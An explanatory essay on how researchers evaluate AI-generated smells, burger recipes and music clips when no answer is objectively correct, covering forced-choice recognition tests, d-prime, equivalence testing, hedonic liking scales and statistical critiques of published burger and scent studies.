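# Evaluating generated smells, foods and music when no answer is objectively correct

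## What can and cannot be correct about a generated smell, food or song

Generative models are computer programs that learn patterns from large collections of examples and produce new things of the same kind. The best-known ones write text or draw pictures, but others compose aromas, invent recipes or generate songs. The quality of these outputs depends on how people smell, taste and hear them, so evaluation relies heavily on having people try them and recording their responses. This is difficult because much of what people might say about a smell, a burger or a song can't be marked right or wrong.

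How far a generated result can be checked for correctness depends on the request. *AromaGen* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scent dispenser worn around the neck, with twelve cartridges, most of them filled with essential oils. A language model turns the user's description of a smell into proportions of the twelve materials, and fans blow them towards the user's nose. When the request was for an orange, the researchers kept a real navel orange at hand so that people could compare the two smells. In a smaller, open-ended session, a woman asked for "Sister's hug" and got a floral, sweet smell. She teared up, rated it 7 out of 7 and said it reminded her of her sister. There was no reference smell for that request, so if someone else had thought the same mixture smelled like fabric softener, that would not have made her wrong.

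A rater is anyone who judges, expert or not, and an item is one thing put before a rater, such as an aroma, a burger or a music clip. A reference is a real smell, food or recording that a generated item can be compared with, such as the navel orange. Ground truth is an answer that is correct no matter who judges. The orange request has some ground truth, but "sister's hug" has none.

### Four questions an evaluation may ask

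An evaluation can test whether people recognise what the output is supposed to be, how close it is to a reference, whether it fulfils the request, or whether people like it. It is easy to test one of these and report the result as if it were evidence for another.

Recognition has the clearest ground truth. In a forced-choice test, the rater picks one of several items, and the experimenters know which one the model composed as an orange, so the pick is either right or wrong. But a smell doesn't have to be very like an orange for raters to pick correctly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a mixture with citrus and vanilla tones, which people might well match to an orange when the alternatives are blue cheese and garlic. For food and music, a recognition test often reveals little because the answer is obvious, as it is with a burger. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation*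 (Kader and Karmaker, 2025) describes the closest musical equivalent, in which listeners try to tell human compositions from machine ones. That test also has a right answer, but it concerns where the piece came from.

Closeness to a reference has a definite answer once somebody fixes a measure of distance, but that answer depends largely on the measure chosen. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*, Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026) trained a model on 2,216 human recipes and then generated recipes at random until one matched a reference recipe for the Big Mac, which was not in the training data. The official recipe is secret, so they built the reference from four published imitations. Their difference score adds one point for every ingredient that appears in only one of the two recipes, and one point for every shared ingredient whose amounts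 differ by a factor of two or more. A score of zero counts as a match, and the model needed 7.3 million attempts on average to produce a match.

A formula determines whether a recipe scores zero, so no rater's opinion can change the result. But the formula treats 50 grams of cheese as a match for 99 grams, and it ignores cooking. The restaurant survey in the same paper didn't test the match either, because the chefs cooked five other generated burgers and the Big Mac in the survey was a real one from the chain. The claim that the model "rediscovered" the Big Mac is therefore correct in the sense that the formula defines, but people would have to eat the generated version to find out whether it tastes like a Big Mac.

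Raters can also judge closeness themselves, for instance by scoring the generated orange smell against the real one from 1 to 7. There is no formula for checking their scores, but other raters can smell the same real orange. Even a perfect score for closeness doesn't guarantee quality. Kader and Karmaker point out that a generated piece of music can share the statistical features of a set of reference recordings and still be boring or out of tune.

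Some requests set a measurable goal, so an output can be checked against it. To find a nutritious burger, Tac and colleagues generated a million recipes, ranked them by the healthy eating index (a US government score for how well food follows dietary guidelines) and took the most frequently repeated recipe in the top 5%. This bean burger scored 63.12, against 33.71 for the Big Mac, so it met the request. It did badly on a separate test, overall liking, where the 101 diners in their survey gave it a mean of 3.8 out of 7, against 5.3 for the Big Mac.

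Music prompts usually mix requirements that a listener can check with ones that a listener can only judge. A listener can check whether a clip has the saxophone the prompt asked for, but people may disagree about whether it sounds melancholy. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) had 31 expert raters compare 4,027 pairs of generated clips and vote twice on each pair, once for the clip that followed the prompt better and once for the better piece of music. The raters had to read the prompt before listening, so that they would not persuade themselves afterwards that a clip matched it. The two votes agreed about 82% of the time. In the rest, raters chose one clip for following the prompt and the other as the better music.

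Raters agreed about as often on musicality as on fit to the prompt, although fit sounds like the factual question. When three annotators judged 500 of the pairs again, they matched the original votes 75.2% of the time on musicality and 75.0% on fit.

An evaluation cannot answer this question if the raters never learn what the request was. *TuneJury* (2026) notes that the raters for MusicPrefs, an existing collection of votes on music clips, heard the pairs without seeing the prompts. With "Sister's hug", by contrast, a single person knew first-hand what the request meant. Chen and colleagues asked her how well the smell matched her expectation. They report the answers from that session as "perceived similarity", which is a little misleading because there was no physical reference to compare the smell with.

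A diner who gives the Big Mac 2 out of 7 has made no mistake, because how much someone likes a food can't be correct or incorrect. For the same reason, the mean of 5.3 is not an estimate of some true deliciousness that the diners were trying to detect. However, claims about the diners can be mistaken. For example, someone who runs a survey badly could wrongly conclude that people who eat at this restaurant like the Big Mac more than the bean burger.

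A system's measured lead can also depend on which aspect is being judged. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) compares a new music generator with an older one, AudioLDM2, using separate votes on several aspects. The new system's net lead (its share of wins minus its share of losses) was 71 percentage points on audio quality and 13 on fit to the prompt. A developer who reported only one of these numbers could make the improvement seem much larger or smaller, depending on which they chose.

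### What judgements are worth without ground truth

Liking scores are not necessarily arbitrary, even if nobody can be wrong about what they like. Researchers can test for arbitrariness by checking whether a person's scores change from one week to the next, are unrelated to other people's scores, and fail to predict what the person does later.

In *A dataset of laymen olfactory perception for 74 mono-molecular odors*, 60 people rated six odours and then rated them again about a week later. Their two sets of pleasantness ratings correlated at 0.81, where 1 is perfect correspondence and 0 is none, while their intensity ratings correlated at only 0.63. People were therefore more consistent about how much they enjoyed a smell than about how strong it was, even though strength seems more objective.

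People also share a good part of their taste. Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, had 394 people rate 11 odours in Scotland, Pakistan, Tanzania and Papua. The four groups largely agreed on the order, with strawberry, peach and jasmine near the top and fish, garlic and butter near the bottom, though they differed in how high or low they rated them. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, the average correlation between one rater and another was 0.83, but the odours ranged from faeces to strawberry, so high agreement was to be expected. Agreement about such extremes does not carry over to much harder cases, such as comparing two competent burgers. The remaining variation in ratings is partly personal taste and partly noise, meaning change when the same rater judges the same item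 again.

The evidence on prediction is more mixed. *Predicting Odor Pleasantness with an Electronic Nose* describes a chemical sensor that predicted how pleasant Israeli and Ethiopian raters would find new odours about as accurately as a new human smeller would, so pleasantness ratings must follow some pattern. Predicting what people will eat is harder. *Liking for Sweet Taste, Sweet Food Intakes, and Sugar Intakes* reports a correlation of 0.295 between how pleasant people found sweet foods and how much of their breakfast, by weight, was sweet, which accounts for about 9% of the variation between people. In *Children's liking and wanting of snack products*, whether children chose a snack was related to how much they liked it after eating it for three weeks, but not to how much they liked it beforehand.

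The snack result shows why researchers distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, and validity is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. Even if the children's first ratings had been perfectly repeatable, they would still have been a poor guide to what the children chose three weeks later. Similarly, to find "delicious" recipes, Tac and colleagues used how often the model generated a recipe as a stand-in for tastiness, reasoning that popular combinations are popular because people enjoy them. Anyone can repeat that count with a large enough sample, but its validity as a measure of deliciousness had to be tested with diners.

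Asking the same thing in two ways can increase confidence in validity. In *The Salt Flip*, people both scored and ranked the same dishes, and the results were consistent, though the rankings revealed some differences that the scores missed. Tac and Kuhl (2026), in *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods*, used one burger survey to fit statistical models that predict liking from diners' other answers, such as whether the patty was tough or had an odd aftertaste. On a separate survey, the models' average errors were at most 0.52 points on a 7-point scale. These results show that people's answers are consistent with one another, but not that anyone would order the burger.

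Developers also put such judgements to direct use. Preference feedback is the name for human choices or ratings that serve to select outputs or to train a model. Since nobody can hire listeners for every clip a system produces, developers often use the feedback to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. The one that Ma and colleagues built takes a prompt and a clip and returns two scores, one for musicality and one for fit to the prompt. For each kind of score, the predicted chance that a rater prefers clip A to clip B is

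P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the model until these predicted chances fit the votes as well as possible.

The best version of the model agreed with the original musicality vote on 78.2% of the 500 test pairs. Human annotators who judged the same pairs a second time agreed with that vote on 75.2%. The votes are not ground truth, and another listener would probably have agreed with the model on some of the 22% of pairs where it differed from the original vote.

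### Why smell and taste are harder to test than sound

A music clip is a file, so thousands of people can play the same recording, even years apart, though their headphones and rooms will differ. Smells and burgers can't be shared this way because somebody has to make each one.

Whoever cooks a generated recipe affects the result. The burger model outputs only ingredients and amounts, not cooking instructions, so Tac and colleagues had an executive chef work out how to prepare each recipe and a separate group of chefs cook it. In the later study by Tac and Kuhl, the chef also adjusted the quantities, and they accept that the scores reflect the whole collaboration between chef and model. *Texture Independently Drives Liking in AI-Generated Alternative Protein Burgers* (2026) lists the usual precautions for a restaurant test: the same chefs, the same recipes, fresh servings and water between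 samples. The Big Mac was the exception because it did not come from the restaurant's kitchen.

Samples also change over time. In *From musk to body odor*, the researchers presented smells in felt-tip pens, threw each pen away after at most 50 participants, and used all of them within two months. Chen and colleagues' samples were less durable, so they poured drinks fresh for each session and microwaved the hot dogs and other meaty or oily foods just before presenting them. Two experimenters then sniffed each reference and replaced it if either found it too weak.

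The scent dispenser can open only one cartridge at a time, so it delivers a mixture by rapidly alternating half-second puffs and allots ten puffs to each ingredient. A two-ingredient smell takes about ten seconds and a six-ingredient smell about thirty, so raters who compare the two are also comparing experiences of different lengths.

The sense of smell also tires, so Chen and colleagues left ten seconds between smells and handed out small fans to clear the air. They still regard 12 trials per session as close to the practical limit. In their main study, 60 participants completed 720 trials in total. In the first burger survey, 101 diners each tasted six burgers, for a total of 606 tastings. Ma and colleagues collected votes on more than 4,000 pairs of clips.

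The lack of an exact replay is a bigger problem than the small numbers. To compare their new plant-based burgers with the Big Mac, Tac and Kuhl reused the Big Mac's scores from the earlier survey in the same restaurant, and they acknowledge that a randomised comparison within one group of diners would have been a stronger test. Reliability is also harder to measure without an exact replay. Ma and colleagues could give annotators the same 500 pairs of clips again, so any change in the votes had to come from the listeners or their listening conditions. A second tasting needs a second burger, so if the score drops from 6 to 4, the diner may have changed or the patty may have been grilled two minutes longer.

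## Recognition and similarity tests: comparing a generated smell with a real one

Chen and colleagues compared their scent dispenser's output with real smells using a forced-choice test and direct similarity ratings, and the two methods give rather different impressions of how good the dispenser is.

### How the dispenser gets its recipes

Each of the twelve cartridges represents a family of smells. The citrus cartridge holds orange and lemon oil, the sweet one vanilla and almond, and the savoury one seaweed, fenugreek and garlic. The language model had no special training in composing smells. Its instructions include a short description of each cartridge, and its recipes usually use two to six cartridges.

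The model can work from those instructions alone or with added examples. To build the database of examples, three of the researchers smelled the system's attempts at 50 real targets next to the real things, scored each attempt for similarity and said what should change. For each new request, the software finds the five entries whose targets are closest in meaning and gives the model their recipes, scores and comments. The model's instructions are to stay close to a recipe that scored 6 or 7 for a closely matching target, and to treat a low-scoring one as a warning.

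The main study compared recipes from three sources: the model with examples, the model without examples, and human experts, who had composed all 50 targets from the same cartridges. Each source had 20 participants. The targets included lavender, garlic, durian, incense and a hot dog with hot sauce. Each participant got 12 targets, one from each smell family.

### The forced-choice test, step by step

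A blindfolded participant first smelled a real item, such as a navel orange in a paper cup, and learned its name. The participant then smelled three candidates in random order: the generated orange and two distractors, one a generated smell meant to be something else and the other a real smell of something else. The participant picked the candidate closest to the real orange, and only the generated orange counted as correct.

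Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Participants were right in 490 of 720 trials, or 68.1%, and luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large over so many trials.

Still, some of the correct picks must have been lucky guesses. The usual correction supposes that the rater truly recognises the target in a share D of the trials and guesses blindly in the rest. If C is the share of correct answers and G is the chance level, then

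C = D + (1 − D) × G, and therefore D = (C − G) / (1 − G).

For the dispenser, D is (0.681 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about 0.52, which implies that participants recognised the target in roughly half the trials. This estimate is crude because it assumes that people either discriminate perfectly or guess, an assumption that Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, calls almost always unreasonable. A rater may have a faint hunch about citrus, which is more reliable than a guess but less reliable than recognition.

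A measure called d-prime (written d′) allows for hunches. Each candidate gives the rater some impression of likeness to the orange, and that impression varies from sniff to sniff. Suppose it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the curve for the generated orange is centred d′ higher than the curve for the distractors. The rater picks whichever candidate seems most orange-like at that moment. If the generated orange makes an impression of strength z, the rater gets it right when both distractors fall below z. Adding this up over every possible z gives

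P(correct) = ∫ φ(z − d′) Φ(z)² dz,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the share of it that lies below z. A d′ of zero gives one third, as it should. Christensen works through a case with 10 correct answers in 15 trials, or 66.7%, which comes to a d′ of 1.12. By the same formula, the dispenser's 68.1% comes to about 1.17. The generated targets were therefore clearly ahead of the distractors on average, but the two curves still overlap a good deal.

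The correct answer always came from the device around the participant's neck, while one of the wrong answers always came from a cup held near the nose. Participants compared the real target with the generated one after each pick, so an attentive person could have worked out fairly soon that the cup was never right. That person would then have had a 50% chance of guessing correctly, rather than one in three.

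The main finding still holds, because 68.1% is also far above 50%. But if every participant had caught on, the share corrected for guessing would fall from 0.52 to 0.36. The cup could also have misled people, since the real orange had come in a cup too. Chen and colleagues break the errors down by smell family, not by whether the wrong pick was real or generated, so it is hard to tell which of these happened, if either did.

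### How much depends on the distractors

Both distractors always came from a different smell family than the target. The distractors for the generated orange might have been garlic and incense, but never lemonade or mango.

Participants' error rate depended heavily on which distractor was paired with the target. When one smell was citrus and the other was "perfumed and clean" (shampoo or hand sanitiser, for example), participants wrongly chose the distractor 41.9% of the time. When one was citrus and the other savoury, they did so only 2.9% of the time. Choosing other distractors could therefore have raised or lowered the score substantially, even with the same recipes.

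Clinical smell tests, in which patients pick the name of a smell from a list, often include a wrong name that is similar to the right one. *Improving olfactory assessment* analyses a standard test that offers the right name, one similar name and two unrelated ones. When they answered wrongly, people with a weaker sense of smell tended to choose the unrelated names, while people with a better one tended to choose plausible alternatives. A test without a similar name cannot detect that second kind of mistake. People can also rule out some names without identifying the smell. In *Development of a simplified smell test to identify Parkinson's disease*, patients who smelled mint could rule out chive and onion and still not settle on mint.

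Another problem is that the smell families used to choose the distractors are largely the same families that the cartridges represent. A simple baseline that opened the citrus cartridge for every citrus target and the spice cartridge for every spice target might often pass without composing anything, because neither distractor belongs to the target's family. The study didn't test such a baseline, so we don't know how much of the 68.1% is due to the language model's recipes and how much to a sensible choice of oils.

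Participants did best on the chemical and solvent family (83%) and the citrus family (80%), where the cartridges already contain something close to several targets, such as cognac oil for whiskey and orange oil for orange. They did worst on sweet smells (45%), spice (52%) and woody smells (57%). Each family had 60 trials, so 45% is 27 correct picks, which guessing would match or beat about one time in 25. Among single targets, participants were right in all 17 trials for mint mouthwash and in 4 of 14 for cinnamon roll, slightly below chance. Having a vanilla and almond cartridge evidently did not make sweet targets easy, so the simple rival would probably struggle with some families too.

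Another sign that the test is coarse is that different recipes scored about the same. On average, the recipes from the model with examples overlapped with the experts' recipes by only about 60%, yet overall accuracy for the two sources differed by about one percentage point. For black pepper, the model took about three quarters of the mixture from the clove and cumin cartridge, while the experts took 14%. There may be many equally good ways to approximate a smell with twelve cartridges, or the distractors may have been so easy to reject that a mediocre recipe did as well as a good one.

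### Rating the similarity directly

After each pick, the participant smelled the real target and the generated one again and rated their similarity from 1 to 7. The first ratings averaged 4.09 for the model with examples, 3.79 for the experts and 3.77 for the model without examples. People could pick out the generated smells about two thirds of the time, but rated their similarity only about halfway up the scale. Even for the model with examples, only 19.6% of the ratings were 6 or 7.

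The two measures were only weakly related. Generated smells got an average rating of 4.06 when the participant had picked them correctly and 3.51 when the participant had not. The correlation was 0.17, so whether someone picked correctly accounts for about 3% of the variation in their ratings. Some of the weakness is unavoidable because a single right-or-wrong pick is a noisy measurement. But the pick also depends on the distractors in a way that the rating does not. For example, a participant can easily recognize a poor imitation of orange when the alternative is garlic, but can mistake a decent imitation of cinnamon roll for apple pie.

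A similarity rating can show improvement after recognition has reached its ceiling. Mouthwash already scores 17 out of 17 on recognition, so a better recipe couldn't raise its score. But similarity ratings are harder to interpret. A worthless smell would score 33.3% by chance in the forced-choice test, but nobody knows what it would score on the similarity scale, or what a second real orange would score against the first. An average of 4.09 would be respectable if two real oranges averaged 5.5, but rather poor if garlic averaged 3 against an orange. Researchers could find out by having participants rate both kinds of pair as well.

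### "No significant difference" is not equivalence

The results for the three sources of recipes were as follows. The d′ values come from the formula above.

| Source of recipe | Correct picks | Corrected for guessing | d′ | First similarity rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with examples | 170 of 240 (70.8%) | 0.56 | 1.27 | 4.09 |
| Experts | 167 of 240 (69.6%) | 0.54 | 1.22 | 3.79 |
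| Model without examples | 153 of 240 (63.7%) | 0.46 | 1.01 | 3.77 |

No difference between groups was statistically significant, in either the picks or the ratings. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues describe the model with examples as "performing comparably" to the experts, but later in the paper they say that the result does not establish equivalence.

A significance test checks whether the data would be too surprising if there were no difference. Unsurprising data can mean that there is no difference, or that the study was too small to reveal one. If we treat the trials as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap between the model with examples and the experts runs from 7 percentage points in the experts' favour to 9 in the model's. For the model with and without examples, it runs from about 1 point against the examples to about 15 in favour of them. So we can't tell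 from this study whether the database of examples is useless or very valuable.

An equivalence test reverses the usual starting assumption that there is no difference. Before seeing any data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would ignore. They then assume the true difference is at least that large, and claim equivalence only if the data rule this out in both directions. This requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin.

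For the model with examples and the experts, that interval runs from about −6 to +8 points, which fits within a margin of 10 points but not 5. I think a 10-point margin is too generous because it is larger than the measured gain from giving the model examples.

 

Chen and colleagues set no margin in advance, and choosing one after seeing the results would defeat its purpose. With a margin of 5 points, the study would need about 1,440 trials per group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if the two sources were equally good. At 12 trials per person, that is 120 people in each group instead of 20.

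More participants would not solve every problem, because the study did not assign people to groups at random. The group for the model with examples went first, followed by the group for the experts' recipes and then the group for the model without examples. The first group had 17 women out of 20, and the second had 9. The first group also rated its own expertise in smell higher, at 3.2 out of 5 against 2.6 in each of the others. If its members were better at smelling, that may have inflated the recognition score of the model with examples. Anything else that changed during the study, such as how practised the experimenters were, could also have affected the comparison.

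The model's examples came from a database that covered the same 50 targets as the test. When a participant got the orange, the model could draw on earlier attempts at an orange and on what people had said about them, and the database kept growing as participants gave feedback. This is not especially unfair to the experts, who had also worked on those 50 targets with the real things in front of them. But the 70.8% is weak evidence of how the system would handle a smell it has no record of. The 63.7% for the model without examples is a better guide, although the researchers had already adjusted the oils after trying out an earlier list of 50 smells.

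Other researchers have been less careful about equivalence. In *Overview of AI-Based Scent Creation*, Nakamoto and Aleixandre (2026) describe a test in which 40 people compared seven essential oils with imitations that a machine had blended from 20 components. It was a triangle test, in which the rater gets three samples, two of them the same, and picks the odd one out. The test found no significant difference for any of the seven oils, and they conclude that reproduction "was basically achieved". A Tokyo Tech news item, *Scientists Artificially Recreate Smells Successfully Using an Olfactory Display*, makes the stronger claim that the scents "could be successfully replicated".

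If each person judged each oil once, a significant result required at least 19 correct answers out of 40, while guessing would give about 13. If one person in five could reliably tell the imitation from the real oil, the test would miss the difference about half the time. Nakamoto and Aleixandre also mention that participants sometimes used differences in smell, strength or airflow as clues, which suggests that some could tell the samples apart.

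Triangle tests are also harder than the forced-choice test described earlier, because nobody tells the rater what kind of difference to look for. In Christensen's examples, a d′ of 1.29 gives only 46.7% correct answers in a triangle test, while a smaller d′ of 1.12 gives 66.7% when raters know what to look for. Raters can therefore score near chance in a triangle test even when the difference is fairly large.

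The same data can support both difference and equivalence, or neither. *sensR part2*, a set of worked examples from the Technical University of Denmark, includes a triangle test with 40 correct answers out of 100. That is too few to show that people can tell the products apart, but too many to show that fewer than one in five can. With 80 correct answers out of 200, which is also 40%, both tests can be significant, showing that some people can tell the products apart but fewer than one in five can.

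### Matching a smell to words

These tests all need a real smell for comparison. Manuel Aleixandre, Dani Prasetyawan and Takamichi Nakamoto worked without one in *Generative Diffusion Network for Creating Scents* (2025). Their model takes descriptors, such as "floral" and "sweet", and produces a recipe for blending essential oils.

It does this using mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks a substance into charged fragments and records how many there are of each mass, which gives 201 numbers for each oil. The researchers had spectra for 166 oils, along with descriptors from fragrance databases and manufacturers. They kept the nine most common descriptors: fresh, wood, herbal, floral, spicy, green, warm, sweet and balsamic. During training, they added random noise to an oil's spectrum, and the model learned to recover the original using the oil's descriptors. To create a new scent, the model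 starts with pure noise and the requested descriptors, and turns the noise into a new spectrum.

A spectrum has no smell, so a second step finds the mixture of real oils whose combined spectrum is closest to it, with no oil in a negative amount. This works because a mixture's spectrum is close to the weighted sum of its ingredients' spectra. Different starting noise gives slightly different recipes for the same descriptors.

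Fourteen untrained people then tested the blends in double-blind tests. In the main test, they matched generated blends to sets of descriptors. According to Science Tokyo's *Generative AI masters the art of scent creation* (2025), every comparison was significant at the 5% level. If each person gave one answer and had a 50% chance of guessing correctly, significance would require at least 11 correct answers out of 14. Participants also succeeded when they identified which of two scents had an added descriptor, and when they compared generated blends with natural oils that lacked the descriptor.

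In a later demonstration, 26 visitors did the matching test with a machine that blended the scents from 20 components, and they got 62.2% right. This is close to the 63.7% for the scent dispenser's model without examples, but guessing gives 50% here, which is higher than in the dispenser's test. After correction for guessing, the visitors' score is 0.24 against the dispenser's 0.46, and d′ is about 0.44 against 1.01. The tasks differ too much to rank the two systems.

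Success at matching shows that the descriptors change the smell in a way people can perceive, and that ordinary people use these words somewhat as fragrance catalogues do. It does not show that a blend has every quality in the request. If one blend is meant to be floral and sweet and the other woody and spicy, a rater who notices only the floral quality can match both correctly. Matching also does not show that anyone would have thought of the word unprompted. *Free odor identification engages domain-general cognitive abilities in old adults* describes a procedure that separates unprompted naming from recognition, in which participants first try to name a smell freely and see a list of four names only if they fail.

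The comparisons are also relative, so a rater who says one blend is woodier than another may think neither is very woody. And because the natural oils in the comparison lacked the descriptor being tested, the tests don't show whether the model's woody blend is woodier than sandalwood oil.

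## Blind liking tests: scoring generated food on a rating scale

A scent can be recognisably woody and still be unpleasant, so researchers also have to ask people whether they like what a model has made. A standard method in food science is the blind liking test, in which people taste samples without knowing what they are and rate each one on a scale from dislike to like.

### How people put a number on liking

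The best-known scale is the 9-point hedonic scale ("hedonic" means to do with pleasure). David Peryam and his colleagues developed it in the late 1940s at a US Army food research institute to find out which foods soldiers liked. The scale runs from "dislike extremely" (1) through "neither like nor dislike" (5) to "like extremely" (9). The steps in between use "slightly", "moderately" and "very much".

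Many studies use only seven points. In the first burger survey, Tac and colleagues gave diners a choice of "like very much", "like", "like somewhat", a neutral middle, and three matching degrees of dislike. A mean of 5.3 on this scale is between "like somewhat" and "like", while 3.8 is just below neutral. On a 9-point scale, 5.3 would be barely above neutral, so raw scores from the two scales aren't comparable.

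A liking score doesn't show why people like or dislike a food. Traditionally, food companies learn why from a trained panel, a small group of people who practise with reference samples until they all mean the same thing by "salty" or "chewy". The panel describes the product but usually doesn't rate how nice it is, because after weeks of training its members no longer eat the food as ordinary consumers do. Companies ask untrained consumers for that rating, and they need many of them because tastes differ. Torrico (2025), in *The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies*, notes that the industry uses the two methods together and that consumer panels are usually more expensive.

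Consumers can also give some description of a food through a check-all-that-apply question. Diners in the burger survey ticked the words that fitted from a list of 12 for flavour and 15 for texture. For the bean burger, 51% ticked "dry" and 42% ticked "crumbly / grainy", compared with 18% and 7% for the Big Mac, which partly explains why they didn't like the bean burger.

The method is quick, but a tick doesn't show how dry the burger was, and an empty box may only mean that the diner didn't think about dryness. Some of the words also express approval rather than describe the food. In the statistical model that Tac and Kuhl fitted to their later survey, "good aftertaste" had the largest positive effect of any flavour word, and diners who ticked it scored the flavour 1.12 points higher, other things being equal. But ticking "good aftertaste" is already a way of saying that you like the flavour,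 so a cook can't learn much from this result. A cook can learn more from "tough", which went with a texture score 1.33 points lower.

### Why a liking score is not like a weight

"Like" is a higher rating than "like somewhat", but averaging the scores also assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. Nobody knows whether the step from "like somewhat" to "like" is as big as the step from "like" to "like very much".

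Suppose every diner gives burger A a 5, while half give burger B a 7 ("like very much") and half give it a 3 ("dislike somewhat"). Both burgers average 5. If the last step on the scale is larger than the others, so that "like very much" should count as 8, burger B scores higher, with an average of 5.5. If instead "dislike somewhat" should count as 2, B scores lower, with an average of 4.5. A tie between two means can therefore depend entirely on the spacing between the labels, especially when one of the foods divides opinion.

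Laboratory measurements don't establish the spacing of the scale's points either. *Texture Independently Drives Liking in AI-Generated Alternative Protein Burgers*, the companion paper on the first survey, compared diners' ratings with measurements from a machine that squeezes the patties. It reports hardness from 0.33 to 23.67 newtons, a 70-fold range, while the ratings stayed within a narrow band. Tac, Koosis and Kuhl take this as a sign that people don't perceive texture in proportion to force. That may be true, but a five-point scale couldn't have recorded a 70-fold difference.

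People also use the same scale differently. One diner gives a 7 to any decent burger, while another reserves it for the best burger they've ever eaten. If both rate every burger, this doesn't matter much, because the generous diner's extra points go to all the burgers and cancel out when we compare them. Differences in range don't cancel out, so a diner whose scores run from 1 to 7 has more influence on the gap between two burgers than a diner who only uses 4 to 6.

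### Five generated burgers and a Big Mac

The model behind the first burger survey is a diffusion model, like the one that composed scents from mass spectra, but it generates a recipe in two stages. The first stage chooses which of 146 ingredients to include. During training, a program randomly adds and removes ingredients in a human recipe until nothing of the original is left, and a neural network learns to reverse the changes. The second stage sets the weight of each chosen ingredient by removing noise, as the scent model does.

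The model is much better at choosing ingredients than at setting their quantities. Tac and colleagues report that it gets the frequency of every ingredient right to within one percentage point. For recipes it hadn't seen, its predicted quantities were off by 102 grams on average, a large error for a burger.

The tasting used five generated recipes. The two "delicious" burgers were beef burgers, the most frequently generated recipes among those that differed enough from the human ones. The other three were a mushroom burger, a beef and mushroom blend, and a bean burger.

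All 101 diners ate burgers at least four times a year, and none were vegetarian. Each diner got a quarter of every burger, in random order. The burgers were labelled with three-digit codes such as 413 and 674, which don't suggest a ranking as "A" and "B" might. The mean scores, out of 7, were as follows.

| Burger | Overall liking | Flavour | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious 2 (beef) | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
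| Delicious 1 (beef) | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Big Mac | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Mushroom | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Bean | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The scores of the beef and mushroom blend did not differ significantly from the Big Mac's.

The paper reports mean overall liking scores of 5.7 ± 1.2 for the best burger and 5.3 ± 1.5 for the Big Mac. The second number in each pair is the standard deviation, which measures how much the diners' ratings varied. The margin of error of each mean is much smaller, because 101 people took part.

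To see how big the lead of 0.4 points is, we can divide it by the typical spread of the scores:

0.4 / √((1.2² + 1.5²) / 2) = 0.4 / 1.36 ≈ 0.29.

So the best burger is ahead by about 0.3 standard deviations. We can also ask how often a random diner's score for this burger would be higher than another random diner's score for the Big Mac. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the difference between the two scores has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of √(1.2² + 1.5²) = 1.92, which gives

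P = Φ(0.4 / 1.92) = Φ(0.21) ≈ 0.58,

where Φ is again the share of the standard bell curve below a given value. A coin flip would be 50%, so this is a real but small advantage. In practice diners can only give whole numbers, and a good many of these pairs would be ties. Roughly, the generated burger would win 48% of the time, tie 20% and lose 32%.

The bell curve is only an approximation. With a mean of 5.7 and a standard deviation of 1.2, it puts about 14% of diners above 7, the top of the scale. Under the same assumption, more diners rate the generated burger than the Big Mac at or above each point on the scale, so the generated burger would still rank higher even if the steps between ratings were uneven.

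The mushroom burger scored 4.8 ± 1.8, about 0.3 standard deviations below the Big Mac. Tac and colleagues describe this as "modestly below", which is fair, but their best burger's lead is just as modest. The bean burger trails the Big Mac by a larger margin, 0.94 standard deviations, and a random score for it would beat a random score for the Big Mac only about 25% of the time.

They also conclude that the model found burgers with a much lower environmental impact "without compromising taste", but no single burger in the survey achieved both. The mushroom burger had an impact score of 0.06, compared with 0.93 for the Big Mac, but people liked it less. The beef and mushroom blend rated comparably to the Big Mac on taste, but its impact score was slightly worse, at 1.02.

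### Does the survey show that the burgers are "the same or better"?

The study's hypothesis was that the model could create burgers that "taste the same or better than the classic Big Mac". This hypothesis has different kinds of problems.

Every diner rated every burger, but Tac and colleagues compared the liking scores with Welch's t-test, which treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different people. This loses the main benefit of having everyone taste everything, which is that differences between generous and harsh raters cancel out. Using the published means and spreads, Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the best generated burger's lead over the Big Mac, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time if there were no real difference. If people's scores for the two burgers were correlated at 0.3, a paired test would lower the p-value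 to about 0.015. So this mistake probably made the evidence look weaker than it is. It would have favored the generated burger only if people who liked that burger tended to dislike the Big Mac.

Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. Comparing five burgers with the Big Mac on three liking questions takes 15 tests. If no burger differed from the Big Mac and the tests were independent, there would be about a 54% chance of at least one significant result. Tac and colleagues made no correction, saying they had planned all the tests. Planning stops researchers from picking only the tests that worked, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a false positive across the 15 tests.

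The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0033. The bean burger's three deficits remain significant at this threshold, but the three leads over the Big Mac do not. The best burger's lead in overall liking and both beef burgers' leads in flavour have p-values of about 0.04. Even a paired test with a correlation of 0.5 would only lower the p-value for the overall lead to 0.004, still slightly above the threshold. This correction is strict, particularly for questions as closely related as flavour and overall liking. Even so, the results provide overwhelming evidence that diners disliked the bean burger but only weak evidence that they preferred the generated burgers.

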